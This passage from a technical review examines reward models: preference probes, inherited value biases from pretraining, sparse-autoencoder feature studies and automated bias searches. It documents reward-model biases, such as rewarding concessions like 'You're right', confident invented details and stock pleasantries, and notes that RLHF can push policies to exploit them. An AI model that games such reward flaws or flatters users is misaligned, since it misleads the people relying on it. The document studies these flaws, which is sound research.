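Galatolo and Beloucif consider an accuracy of about 60% close to the best possible, because they put annotator agreement on HH-RLHF at about 63%. But annotator agreement is only a lower bound on the best possible accuracy, and full reward models do considerably better. They also report that the average activations of preferred and rejected replies lie at least 2.63 standard deviations apart. If a single direction separated the replies that well, a cut-off along it would label about 90% of individual replies correctly. The probes found no such direction, so the statistic probably adds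 up many small differences, some due to chance, across thousands of dimensions.

Even a weak probe can be useful. Galatolo and Beloucif trained one on 500 labelled pairs, used it to label up to 50,000 more, and tuned a language model on the result. With another language model as judge, this beat tuning directly on the same 500 labels for four of the five language models they tried. On HH-RLHF, direct tuning needed between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels to match the probe-based method with 500. The probe's labels are wrong about 40% of the time, but if the errors are fairly random, they partly cancel over tens of thousands of pairs. The tuned model would learn any systematic errors. On HH-RLHF, the probe's errors were concentrated in pairs where the two replies had similar lengths. Galatolo and Beloucif suggest that these are the most subjective cases, but the probe may instead be relying partly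 on length.

Galatolo and Beloucif also gave the language models a written standard and asked them directly which reply was better. On HH-RLHF, none of the five did noticeably better than chance, and the largest, Qwen 3 14B, agreed with only 47.2% of the labels. It agreed with 89.9% on Nectar, a dataset whose rankings come from GPT-4. They conclude that small models hold a preference signal in their activations that doesn't show up in their answers. But Qwen 3 14B's score on Nectar suggests that its low score on HH-RLHF is probably not due to an inability to compare replies. It may have applied a different standard from Anthropic's crowdworkers. The probe had 500 examples of what the crowdworkers liked, while the model had only general instructions.

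Tuning may also make some people's preferences harder to read. On PRISM, which records each annotator's background, preferred and rejected replies had distinct average activations in the pretrained model, but the difference shrank or vanished in the tuned version. A reward model built on a tuned language model may therefore start with less information about such preferences than one built on the pretrained version.

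### Much higher scores on UltraFeedback

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) report the highest accuracies in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They tuned three language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters using six methods, and trained a linear probe at every layer before and after tuning. At the best layer, accuracy before tuning was 76.6% for SmolLM3, 84.4% for Llama 3.2 and 89.0% for Qwen3. After tuning with KTO, which learns from replies marked individually as good or bad, it rose to 92.2%, 95.8% and 97.0%. DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs, left accuracy unchanged for SmolLM3 and lowered it by about four points for each of the other two models.

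These results don't show what pretraining provides, because the models labelled "base" are public versions that had already learned to follow instructions. The preferences are also not human, because the labels in UltraFeedback come from a language model's ratings. Those ratings may be more consistent than crowdworkers' votes and easier to predict from another language model's activations.

Test data may also have leaked into the training data. Sinha and colleagues gave the probe each difference vector and its negative, with opposite labels, which is how Kirin's first version built its data. They then used five-fold cross-validation, testing on each fifth of the data after training on the other four. They do not state that they kept both rows from a pair in the same fifth. If they divided the rows at random, about 80% of the test rows had their negative in the training data.

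Some results fit this suspicion. On UltraFeedback, Galatolo and Beloucif's probes scored 60.2% for the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B and 62.3% for its tuned version, more than 20 points below what Sinha and colleagues report for the same family and size. Part of the gap must come from the amount of training data, since Sinha and colleagues used 10,000 pairs and Galatolo and Beloucif used only 500. A test split by pair would show how much of the gap remains.

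The paper also doesn't specify which end of a text it cut when the text exceeded the 1,024-token limit. According to the main text, the probe uses activations from the last token of each reply, but the appendix says it uses the last token of the request. The appendix can't be right as written, because these models process text from left to right, so their activations at the end of the request are the same whichever reply follows. The appendix also says that the pairs came from the "corresponding" version of UltraFeedback. If this means each tuning method had its own test data, part of KTO's advantage may come from the data.

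Even if the accuracies hold up, they are weak evidence of how well a model behaves. KTO raised the probe's accuracy on Llama from 84.4% to 95.8%, but the model's average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning, barely changed, from 6.33 to 6.31. ORPO, another tuning method, reduced the same model's score to 2.12, yet a probe could still pick the preferred reply from the model's activations 78.6% of the time.

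### Treating probability as reward

A different line of work uses no probe and no preference labels. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a raw number, called a logit, and the probability of a token is proportional to e raised to its logit. One form of reinforcement learning describes an agent in the same way. The agent seeks reward but also keeps its choices varied, and it takes action a in situation s with probability proportional to e^Q(s, a), where Q is the long-run value of the action. *LC-ERD* (2026) argues from this match that the logits are such values, and that we can work backwards from them to a reward for every token:

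r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′), with V(s) = log Σ e^Q(s, a)

Here s′ is the text after adding token a, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports a strong version of the claim: any language model trained to predict the next token contains a powerful general-purpose reward model.

Adding up the rewards over a reply shows what this reward consists of. The logit of a token equals the log of its probability plus V(s). The V terms for neighbouring tokens cancel, which leaves

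total reward = log P(reply given request) + V(start) − V(end)

V(start) is the same for two replies to the same request, and V(end) is zero because nothing follows. The reply with the higher reward is therefore the one the language model was more likely to write. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) arrives at nearly the same quantity, the average log-probability per token, and says it reflects the model's inherent preferences.

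Ranking replies by total log-probability can give the opposite result from ranking them by average log-probability per token. Suppose a reply of 20 tokens has a log-probability of −40 and a reply of 40 tokens has −60. The short reply has the higher total, but the long one has the higher average, at −1.5 per token against −2. These scores alone don't show which reply people would prefer.

The main objection is that the argument works for any text predictor. A model trained only on spam would also have logits, and the same equations would recover a reward that favours spam. The equations re-express likelihood as reward, and people don't always prefer likely text. For example, a common misconception may be more probable than its correction. Leaks and first-position bonuses can't arise here, since there is no training on labels and each reply is scored separately. But the derivation gives no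 reason to expect the scores to agree with human choices, so researchers have to compare them with preference pairs, as they do for a probe.

### What the model itself chooses

A language model's own choices are distinct from human preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks in random order and recorded which one each model carried out. They used these choices to calculate a value for each task. A linear probe trained on 4,000 tasks predicted the values of other tasks with a correlation of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

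These researchers ran two checks that the studies of human preference above lack. First, they trained a second probe on a text-embedding model. It predicted the choices less well, so the language models' activations held something beyond a description of the task. Then they added the original probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Varying the strength and sign of this change moved Gemma's chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

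This evidence is much stronger than any offered for a human-preference direction in Ouro, but no human judgement went into it. The direction tracks what the model will choose under its current instructions. Gemma's probe scored harmless responses above harmful ones by 4.52 on average with no special instructions, but scored the harmful ones higher by 1.15 after a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character. The annotators' choices in HH-RLHF are fixed, so a direction that encoded them should rank the same two replies the same way whatever character the model is playing.

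## Values that reward models inherit from their pretrained models

The probes on Ouro and other models suggest that a reward model inherits many of its features from its pretrained language model. It may also inherit leanings that no annotator expressed. Researchers can't ask a reward model about its values, because it only scores the replies it is given. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) therefore supplied every possible one-token reply.

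### Scoring the whole vocabulary

The question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as a reply, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for models built on Google's Gemma 2. The tokens include words, word fragments, emoji and pieces of code. One model's scores can be compared with each other because they all rate replies to the same question. Because every token was scored, the top token is certain to be that model's highest-scoring one-token reply.

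Christian and colleagues tested ten open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. Nine came from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, and the tenth was the leading 2-billion-parameter model. The table shows two models that one developer trained on the same preference data.

| Reward model | Among the highest scores | Among the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
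| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | "LOVE" (4.56), "felicity" (4.47), "sonder", "wonder", "HOPE" | Words for rape and murder, "Hitler", slurs (down to −9.63) |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | "freedom" (3.36), "LOVE" (3.25), "LIFE", "CONNECTION", "imagination" | ".assertFalse" (−11.43), "homosexuals" (−11.31), "jihadists" (−11.06), other pieces of code |

"Sonder" is a word that a writer coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

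In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the average. The models agreed only partly on which tokens scored high. To compare the models with people, the researchers collected 1.8 million votes from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia (things, people or concepts) and asks which they rank higher. The reward models scored about 7,500 of the same items as replies to a similar question. On average, two reward models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, while a reward model and the human ranking agreed about 65% of the time (converted from rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.29). One model ranked "Sports bra" first, and five ranked "Unconditional love" first.

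Changing "greatest" to "best" made little difference to the scores. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, words with negative meanings scored higher, as they should, but the ranking did not simply reverse. Many tokens scored badly as answers to both questions, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. A one-word score therefore combines a rating of the thing named with a rating of the word's suitability as a reply.

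Reward models give some identity groups low scores. Visitors to EloEverything ranked "Black people" around 203rd, while the reward models' average rank for it was 6,591st. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear mostly in rejected replies in the training data, so the models learned to penalise any mention of them. Consistent with this explanation, "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring short replies to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question under the small Gemma-based model. If the model had only learned to rate the group negatively, the word should have scored well as an answer to the second question. But the researchers did not trace the effect to particular training pairs, and EloEverything's visitors are not a representative sample of people.

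### Two hints of inheritance

Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, and the effect was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Some of it arises because positive words are more common in English. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect was significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". It may be left over from pretraining, since pretrained language models give common words higher probabilities and annotators have no obvious reason to prefer them.

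The second hint came from comparing how the reward models ranked tokens. Whether two models shared a pretrained model explained about 27% of the variation in how similar their rankings were. However, closeness on the RewardBench leaderboard explained much more, and once the researchers accounted for it, sharing a pretrained model explained little extra. The two effects are hard to separate with ten models, since related models are often close together on the leaderboard. For example, Skywork's two Gemma-based models placed third and fifth.

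*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) listed the pretrained model's influence on the reward model as an open question. Christian, Thompson and colleagues studied that question in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). The team consisted of the five researchers who had scored the one-word replies and two others.

### Agency and communion

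The new study replaced hand-picked examples with word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. The Big Two dictionary covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family", "friendship"). The Moral Foundations Dictionary covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The same ten reward models scored 263 words from the first list and 2,040 from the second as replies to 54 questions, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

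When ranking answers to a question about the best thing, Llama-based reward models placed agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models placed communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks from the two families formed bell curves of equal width, a random rank from the family that favours a kind of word would be higher than one from the other family about 61% of the time.

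Llama-based reward models favour agency more than Gemma-based ones do, but they still favour communion over agency. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens in a Llama-based model included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. In a Gemma-based model, they included five communion words and no agency words.

The results for moral foundations were less clear. When the question asked for the best thing in the world, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When it asked for the worst thing, only the difference on care reversed. The family that had ranked authority, loyalty or sanctity words higher as the best thing also ranked them higher as the worst. A stronger preference for loyalty should not also raise the ranking of loyalty words as the worst thing, so these differences may have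 more to do with the words than with the values.

Model size could also have affected the comparison, because three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion. The next two tests used Gemma and Llama models of similar size.

### From log probabilities to reward scores

If the leaning comes from the pretrained model, it should be visible before any reward training. Christian and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on 82 nouns from the Big Two list that are single tokens in both models' vocabularies. They ranked the nouns by the log probability each model gave them as the answer. Agency nouns ranked higher in Llama and communion nouns ranked higher in Gemma, again with a reversal for the worst thing. The pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions.

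They then turned the difference between the two language models into a reward score. In RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal tuned model gives reply y a probability proportional to

start(y) · e^(r(y)/λ)

where r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = λ [log tuned(y) − log start(y)] + constant

Researchers usually apply this formula to a policy and the model it was tuned from, but it works for any two language models that give every reply a nonzero probability. For example, it can give the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

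Ranking tokens directly by the formula puts meaningless ones at the top. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 1% and Llama gives it 30%, for example, the difference in log probability is 3.4. A meaningless token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a hundred million has a difference of 9.2, although both models would almost never write it. The researchers therefore multiplied each difference by the average of the two probabilities, which gives "Freedom" a score of 0.53 here and the meaningless token a score of almost zero. As a check, they tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the weighted score ranked all ten at the top.

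Of the 85,517 tokens the real models share, "Freedom" scored highest, at 0.50. "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39, and the asterisks that mark bold type scored lowest, at −0.51. The score reflects any difference in how the models answer, including formatting habits. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size. Some of that growth could come from the weighting, since a model that puts more of its probability on one answer gets larger scores. The weighting also means that the score is no longer the exact reward that would turn one model into the other.

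### The same preference data, different starting models

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same preference pairs, loss and settings for both. They trained one model from each on about 77,000 preferences from Skywork's dataset, and others on samples of 13,000 to 106,000 preferences from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. Every 1,000 steps, they saved a copy of each model and used it to score every token in its vocabulary.

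On the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the first four, then stayed roughly constant until the end of training. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model did the opposite, raising "families" and lowering "accuracy". The preference data therefore brought the two models' rankings closer together but did not make them match.

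More preference data narrowed the gap between Gemma and Llama, and the choice of dataset made little difference. It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more to largely remove the gap, but this estimate comes from two small models and one pair of values. The researchers used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training all the weights might remove the gap sooner.

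In two other cases, differences remained even after that much training data. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap from both of the others remained after about 100,000 pairs. On the Skywork data, its leaning seemed to grow during training. The "love" and "freedom" models in the first table, which come from the same developer, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. However, their training included an extra term that preserves the network's ability to generate text. That term may also have preserved the original models' leanings, which would make these two models an unusually strong example of inheritance.

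The two runs used the same preference data, so the experiment shows that the starting model affects the scores. Both starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment alone doesn't show that the effect comes from pretraining. That conclusion depends on the log probabilities of the purely pretrained versions.

### Do the rankings carry over to full replies?

Reward models train on full replies, and their scores for anything much shorter can be erratic, as they were for the unfinished sentence about walking the dog. Few preference pairs can provide much evidence about whether "love" is a better one-word answer than "freedom". Without that evidence, the scores have to depend on what the network learned in pretraining, so inheritance is probably easiest to find in one-word replies. The effect on ordinary replies could be much smaller.

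A direct test would use the reward models from the controlled experiment to score pairs of full replies to the same request that differ only in whether they stress independence or relationships. Neither paper does this. Christian and colleagues argue that longer replies reproduce the one-word results, citing the earlier search for high-scoring sequences of several tokens. But Christian and colleagues (2025) report that search for only one reward model, the small Gemma-based one, so it can't show a difference between Gemma and Llama. The replies it found were also very unlike real ones. The highest-scoring answer to "What is the best thing ever?" began "Ultimate answer & undervalued: ** authentic Love.**"

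Other studies show that the pretrained model matters for full replies. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) trained reward models on the same small dataset and found that changing only the pretrained model changed their performance considerably. The reward models must therefore have ranked some pairs of full replies differently, but the result doesn't show whether values contributed to this.

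*RewardBench 2* (2025) had reward models score replies that eight language models wrote to 977 requests. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu ranked replies from their own family slightly but significantly higher than other reward models did. Preference data mattered too, since reward models trained on Tulu's data favoured Tulu's replies more than reward models trained on Skywork's data did. Reward models could favour their own family because of style rather than values, since a family's replies share a writing style and *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models may reward familiar styles.

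*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested open reward models on matched left-leaning and right-leaning political statements, written as full sentences, and all of them scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The researchers then trained new reward models on datasets of true and false statements, starting from Pythia, a family of open pretrained models. They removed the explicitly political items they found, but the left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of 12 cases. Labels about truth are unlikely to teach a political preference, so the lean may have come from Pythia. It could also have come from a subtler pattern in the datasets, and a comparison with a different pretrained model would help to decide.

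*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared the scores that reward models gave to answers in opinion surveys with the answers of different social groups. The scores largely favoured the same groups' opinions across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. This seems to count against inheritance, because we might expect less similarity if each pretrained model passed on its own values. However, pretrained models learn from much of the same text, so they could pass on shared leanings that comparisons between model families would not detect.

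Identity also affects the scores of full replies, but differently from the one-word rankings. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored identical replies after changing only the race or gender of a person mentioned in the request. Scores averaged about 0.24 higher when the request mentioned a white or male person. An offset that is the same for every reply would not change the best policy. But replies written for the white version of a request scored 0.331 higher with that version than with the black version, while replies written for the black version scored only 0.153 higher with the white version. A reply therefore gets about 0.09 extra when scored with the version it was written for, which rewards a policy for treating the two groups differently. The study does not establish whether the pretrained model or the preference data is responsible.

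### What this means for annotators' preferences

Two reward models trained on the same annotators' choices can rank "freedom" and "love" differently, so at least one of the rankings doesn't simply reflect those annotators' preferences. The models represent different objectives despite sharing a base objective. The claim that a reward model encodes its annotators' preferences is safest for distinctions that appear often in the preference pairs, since more data shrank the gap between Gemma and Llama. For distinctions that the pairs rarely test, the score may depend largely on the pretrained model.

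A reward model can rank high on RewardBench and still inherit values from its pretrained model, since reward models from both families reached the top twenty with different leanings. Developers can look for such differences by training two unrelated pretrained models on the same preference data and examining the replies on which they disagree. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both models may have learned the same bias during pretraining.

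## One reward model examined feature by feature

Scores for one-word replies show what a reward model ranks high or low, but not which internal features produce the ranking. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) looked for those features in an early open reward model and tested them by ablation. They published the study as a forum post, and commenters raised objections that apply to the whole approach.

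The reward model had about 7 billion parameters. Its developers made it by training GPT-J, an open language model from 2021, on HH-RLHF.

### Narrowing 32,000 features down to 300

Riggs and Brinkmann trained six sparse autoencoders on the network's activations, one each for layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20 of its 28 layers. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 features, or eight for every dimension of the activations. The training text was 125 million tokens of web pages and HH-RLHF conversations.

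They then ran the reward model on nearly all of the roughly 160,000 pairs in HH-RLHF, leaving out the longest, and kept the 2,000 with the largest gap between the two replies' scores. This selection could miss features that matter mainly when the two scores are close.

Ablating 32,000 features one at a time at each layer would take far too long, so the researchers began with a cheaper estimate called attribution patching. For a feature with activation f, it is

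change in score when the feature is removed ≈ −f × slope

where the slope is how fast the score changes as f changes slightly. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives the slopes for all features at once. *AtP* (2024) puts the cost at two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of texts, however many components a researcher wants to examine.

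The estimate fails when the slope changes between f and zero. Suppose a feature adds 2f − 0.25f² to the score and f is 4. Removing the feature would lower the score by 4 points, but the slope at f = 4 is zero, so the estimated change is zero. Riggs and Brinkmann reduced this error with integrated gradients, which averages the slope at several points between zero and f (they used four). In the example, the slopes at 1, 2, 3 and 4 average 0.75, so the estimated loss is 0.75 × 4 = 3 points.

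Attribution patching is still only a screening step. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimates based on a single slope with the results of real patching. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects and were about twice as large. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component, which respond nonlinearly to the change.

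Riggs and Brinkmann therefore took the 300 features with the largest estimated effects and ablated them one at a time, which took about a hundredth of the computation needed to ablate all 32,000. Ablation reveals which of the 300 had overestimated effects, but it can't recover features left off the list because their effects were underestimated. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) addresses that weakness by measuring a few components exactly and using the errors in their estimates to correct the estimates for the rest.

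### The features and the tests

To interpret a feature, the researchers read the texts whose scores changed most when they ablated it. They then wrote short replies with and without the property they thought the feature represented. If they were right, adding the property should change the score, and ablating the feature should undo that change. A score change from adding the property would show that the reward model favors or penalizes it, but not that this feature is responsible.

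One feature in layer 12 was most active on "know" in "I don't know". In one HH-RLHF pair, it was active only in the preferred reply, and removing it raised that reply's score from 4.79 to 6.02 without affecting the rejected one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a rise of 1.23 points makes the odds that a person prefers the reply about 3.4 times as high. The researchers also wrote a prompt whose intended answer was "I don't know". That answer scored −7.19, lower than both "Paris is the capital of France." and a "yo mama" joke. Removing the feature raised the score of every reply it was active on, but the feature did not account for the whole difference. Punctuation accounted for some of it, since replies with punctuation scored higher.

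Another feature lowered the score of repeated text. Ablating it removed only part of the penalty, so the researchers looked for related features and found one that was active on punctuation after a repetition. The two features' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.14, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This overlap is weak, but about nine times the typical value for random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. In a test of five questions with four wordings of each answer, ablation affected exact repeats most, paraphrases slightly and the comparison replies not at all.

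Web addresses lowered the score through a group of features, including one for "://" after "https" and one for the slash after ".com". A reply with a made-up address scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. Ablating the five strongest of these features did not eliminate this difference.

Two groups of features raised the score. One responded to "No problem!", but only if "Thank you" came before it. When asked about the capital of France, the reward model scored the correct answer above several replies that didn't mention Paris, but it scored the correct answer followed by "Thank you. No problem!" higher still. After the researchers ablated four features connected with the phrase, two padded versions of "The capital of France is Paris." scored the same as the plain answer. The padded version of "France's capital is Paris." scored much lower than before, but still higher than the plain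 answer.

The other group of features responded to admissions of error. Replies scored much higher if they told the user "You're right" and said that the assistant was wrong. The effect appeared with the question about Paris and questions about the author of *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets. Ablating one feature for "I stand corrected" and two for "You're right" lowered the score, but these features again explained only part of the increase.

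Riggs and Brinkmann chose features that suggested interesting tests, and they mention many others that seemed to track good grammar or staying on topic. Their examples therefore don't show how crude the reward model was overall.

### What ablation did not explain

Ablating the features rarely removed the full difference in score, although the researchers spent only a couple of hours trying to explain the rest. There are at least three possible reasons. The autoencoder may split one property among many features, as it did with web addresses, so removing a few leaves the others active. Part of the score may depend on the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which no set of features could explain. The edited replies may also have differed in more than one way, as they did in punctuation in the "I don't know" test.

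Riggs and Brinkmann's experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. One way to test the second would be to feed the rebuilt activations into the rest of the network and measure how much of the score difference disappears. Riggs and Brinkmann suggest training the autoencoder to preserve differences in reward as well as the activations. Zhang and colleagues later built the sparse features into the reward model itself.

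Several features with a large measured effect were active on the names of films and famous people, but adding or removing such names in test replies did not change the score as expected. Riggs came to think that these features respond to items in a list. Labelling them as features for names had seemed obviously right from the texts that activated them, and only the edited replies showed that the labels were wrong or incomplete.

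The autoencoders also did worse at later layers, where their features were harder to interpret. These layers are closest to the reward head, so a feature's effect on the score would be easiest to calculate there. At layer 20, the rebuilt activations pointed in nearly the same direction as the originals, yet a large share of the variation between texts was missing. Riggs and Brinkmann found this combination strange and suggest that activations in a reward model's later layers may not be sums of a few features. Another possibility is that every activation contains the same large component. An autoencoder that reproduced only that component would get the direction almost right for every text but lose the smaller differences that distinguish a good reply from a bad one.

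### Could plain inspection find the same flaws?

One commenter asked whether the autoencoders were necessary. Without them, someone could read replies with their scores, notice that high-scoring replies often contain "thank you", add the phrase to an ordinary reply and check whether the score rises. According to the commenter, AI companies already work this way and find strong biases, such as the bias towards long replies.

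Riggs answered that features can suggest hypotheses and also isolate effects. For example, someone who shortens a reply to test for length bias may delete its final full stop without noticing, and the features would show that a second property had changed. The argument is reasonable, but the study did not test it by running plain inspection on the same reward model.

Later work has strengthened the objection. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) automates plain inspection. In its system, a language model reads several replies with their scores and suggests what the high-scoring ones have in common. Other language models then add each suspected property to ordinary replies, changing as little else as possible. The system keeps properties that raise the score but make the reply worse, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then proposes variations on them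 and repeats the process.

Wang and colleagues applied their search to Skywork-V2-8B, the leading open reward model on RewardBench 2 at the time. It produced 17 candidate biases across 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of them held up on new requests. The strangest was that putting three spaces between words raised the score of replies to questions about politics. The search found this by chance. One sampled reply contained a typing error, so the system first proposed spelling mistakes, which lowered the score, and then tried variations until it reached extra spaces. Wang and colleagues also looked for undesirable sparse autoencoder features that raised the reward. They describe those first attempts as "not as fruitful" but still think the approach is viable.

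OpenAI has also explained reward models from their outputs alone. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, trained a language model to write grading criteria, rewarding it when a judge that followed those criteria made the same choices as the reward model. When the reward model had been trained on the choices of people similar to ChatGPT users, the judge agreed with it on about 76% of new pairs. The criteria therefore leave a good deal unexplained, much as the GPT-J features did. *RewardExplainer* (2026) needed only 50 scored pairs to suggest six potential biases in another reward model.

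Features may be more useful for repairing a reward model than for finding its flaws. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses an encoder similar to a sparse autoencoder to find the properties that a reward model is sensitive to, then adjusts the reward head to depend on them less. Averaged across five reward models, one version of the method raised scores on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points, more than two methods that involve training. *SAFER* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoder features to study and improve how reward models handle safety. A developer who found a bias by reading replies could still use features to remove it, so these results don't answer the commenter's point.

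Reading scored replies can miss a property that almost never appears in them. Wang and colleagues added known biases to a reward model and found that their system detected a bias most often when a good share of the sampled replies had the property and a good share did not. Riggs believed, without having checked, that no assistant reply in HH-RLHF contains "Thank you" followed by a phrase like "My pleasure". If so, reading scored replies would probably never have suggested this combination, which the reward model's features revealed.

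### Where the URL penalty came from

Another commenter objected that the features seemed superficial, since some web addresses are useful and a reward model that penalises all of them models human preference poorly. The commenter wondered whether the reward model really was that crude, or whether sparse autoencoders can only find simple features and miss more sophisticated ones that correct them.

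The forum user nostalgebraist looked for the cause in the training data by counting the pairs in which only one of the two texts contained a given string. The last two columns below are derived from those counts. The final column gives the score difference that would best fit the counts under the Bradley–Terry formula if the reward model scored texts only by whether they contained the string.

| String | Only in the preferred text | Only in the rejected text | Share rejected | Best-fitting effect on score |
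|---|---|---|---|---|
| https:// | 199 | 940 | 83% | −1.55 |
| I don't know | 165 | 230 | 58% | −0.33 |

Penalizing web addresses therefore fits the training labels, so the penalty is part of the base objective. The 42% win rate for "I don't know" is also close to the roughly 43% that Movva and colleagues' results imply for uncertain or deflecting replies in HH-RLHF.

It is less clear why replies with web addresses lose so often, since Anthropic's researchers reported that crowdworkers often preferred replies with dead links. The two findings may be compatible because the data includes comparisons for harmfulness, where a reply that links to dangerous material ought to lose. A reward model that learned to penalise any web address from those comparisons would have generalised too broadly from sensible labels.

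The 199 pairs in which the text with the address won could show how broadly the reward model learned to penalize addresses. As nostalgebraist pointed out, the model may get these pairs wrong, or it may get them right for one of several reasons. Other features may outweigh the penalty, the address features may be less active there and respond to something narrower than their labels suggest, or the model may use features that the autoencoder failed to learn. The study's 2,000 pairs are poorly suited to testing these explanations, because the researchers selected them for large differences in score, and pairs whose features push the score in opposite directions will often have small ones.

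### Crude judgement or fragile scores?

The same commenter also argued that a chatbot would hardly ever write "France's capital is Paris. Thank you. No problem!", so the score may only show that the reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data. On ordinary replies, its scores may depend on subtler properties that these odd examples lack. Riggs agreed that this probably explained the "Thank you" result.

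The objection applies less to the "I don't know" feature, because removing it changed the score of a real reply from HH-RLHF by 1.23 points. The address features also have a clear basis in the training pairs. But in both cases the lowest scores came from replies the researchers wrote themselves, all under 100 tokens, so the size of the effect in ordinary conversation is uncertain.

Fragility would still matter in RLHF, which trains the policy to produce whatever scores well. Another commenter took the results as a reason to keep the policy close to its starting model, so that it rarely writes text on which the scores are meaningless. Wang and colleagues similarly caution that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, since it may be very unlikely to write text that shows them.

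Crude judgement and fragility may also have the same cause. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* used sparse autoencoders to study reward models that reverse their preferences when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. It hypothesizes that these models rely too heavily on features that predict the labels in training but fail when the wording changes. A feature for "://" could be one of these, because it predicts the label for most training pairs that contain a web address but fails when the address is useful.

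### From GPT-J to current reward models

The GPT-J reward model was weak even in 2024. Riggs blamed inconsistent labels in HH-RLHF, the limits of GPT-J and poor separation between preferred and rejected replies. Its developers had trained it on all but the first 20,000 or so pairs. Preferred replies scored an average of 1.04 points higher than rejected ones across the whole dataset, and 1.36 points higher on the pairs used in training. If both figures are correct, preferred replies scored about 1.1 points lower on average than rejected ones in the 20,000 unused pairs. Either those pairs are of a different kind, or one of the figures is wrong. Riggs said he would be very surprised if the reward model behind ChatGPT had the same problems.

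Skywork-V2-8B allows a rough check on that expectation because it has a similar number of parameters but a much better pretrained model and newer preference data. On a broad mix of requests, Wang and colleagues found that adding a link to a response lowered the score the model gave it by 0.84 points. On requests for how-to guides, the drop was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. Some of the penalty may be justified, because the language models that inserted the links may have made them up. Openings such as "Sure" or "Certainly" lowered the score on both sets of requests, whereas the GPT-J model had rewarded a stock pleasantry. The specific features an old reward model favors are therefore a poor guide to what a new one favors.

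The preference for confident answers over admissions of ignorance has been more persistent. Wang and colleagues asked Skywork-V2-8B to score replies about events that never happened. Adding specific invented details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, which corresponds to a predicted 93% chance that a person would prefer the invention. The judge preferred it only 16% of the time. In Sodhi and colleagues' study, the criteria learned from the reward model for ordinary users suggest that it may penalise a refusal to guess and have a mild agreement bias. The criteria learned from a second reward model, trained on the choices of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better, penalise invented details. The two groups judged different requests and replies, so differences in their preferences may not fully explain the contrast.

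## Agreement with the user as a feature of reward models

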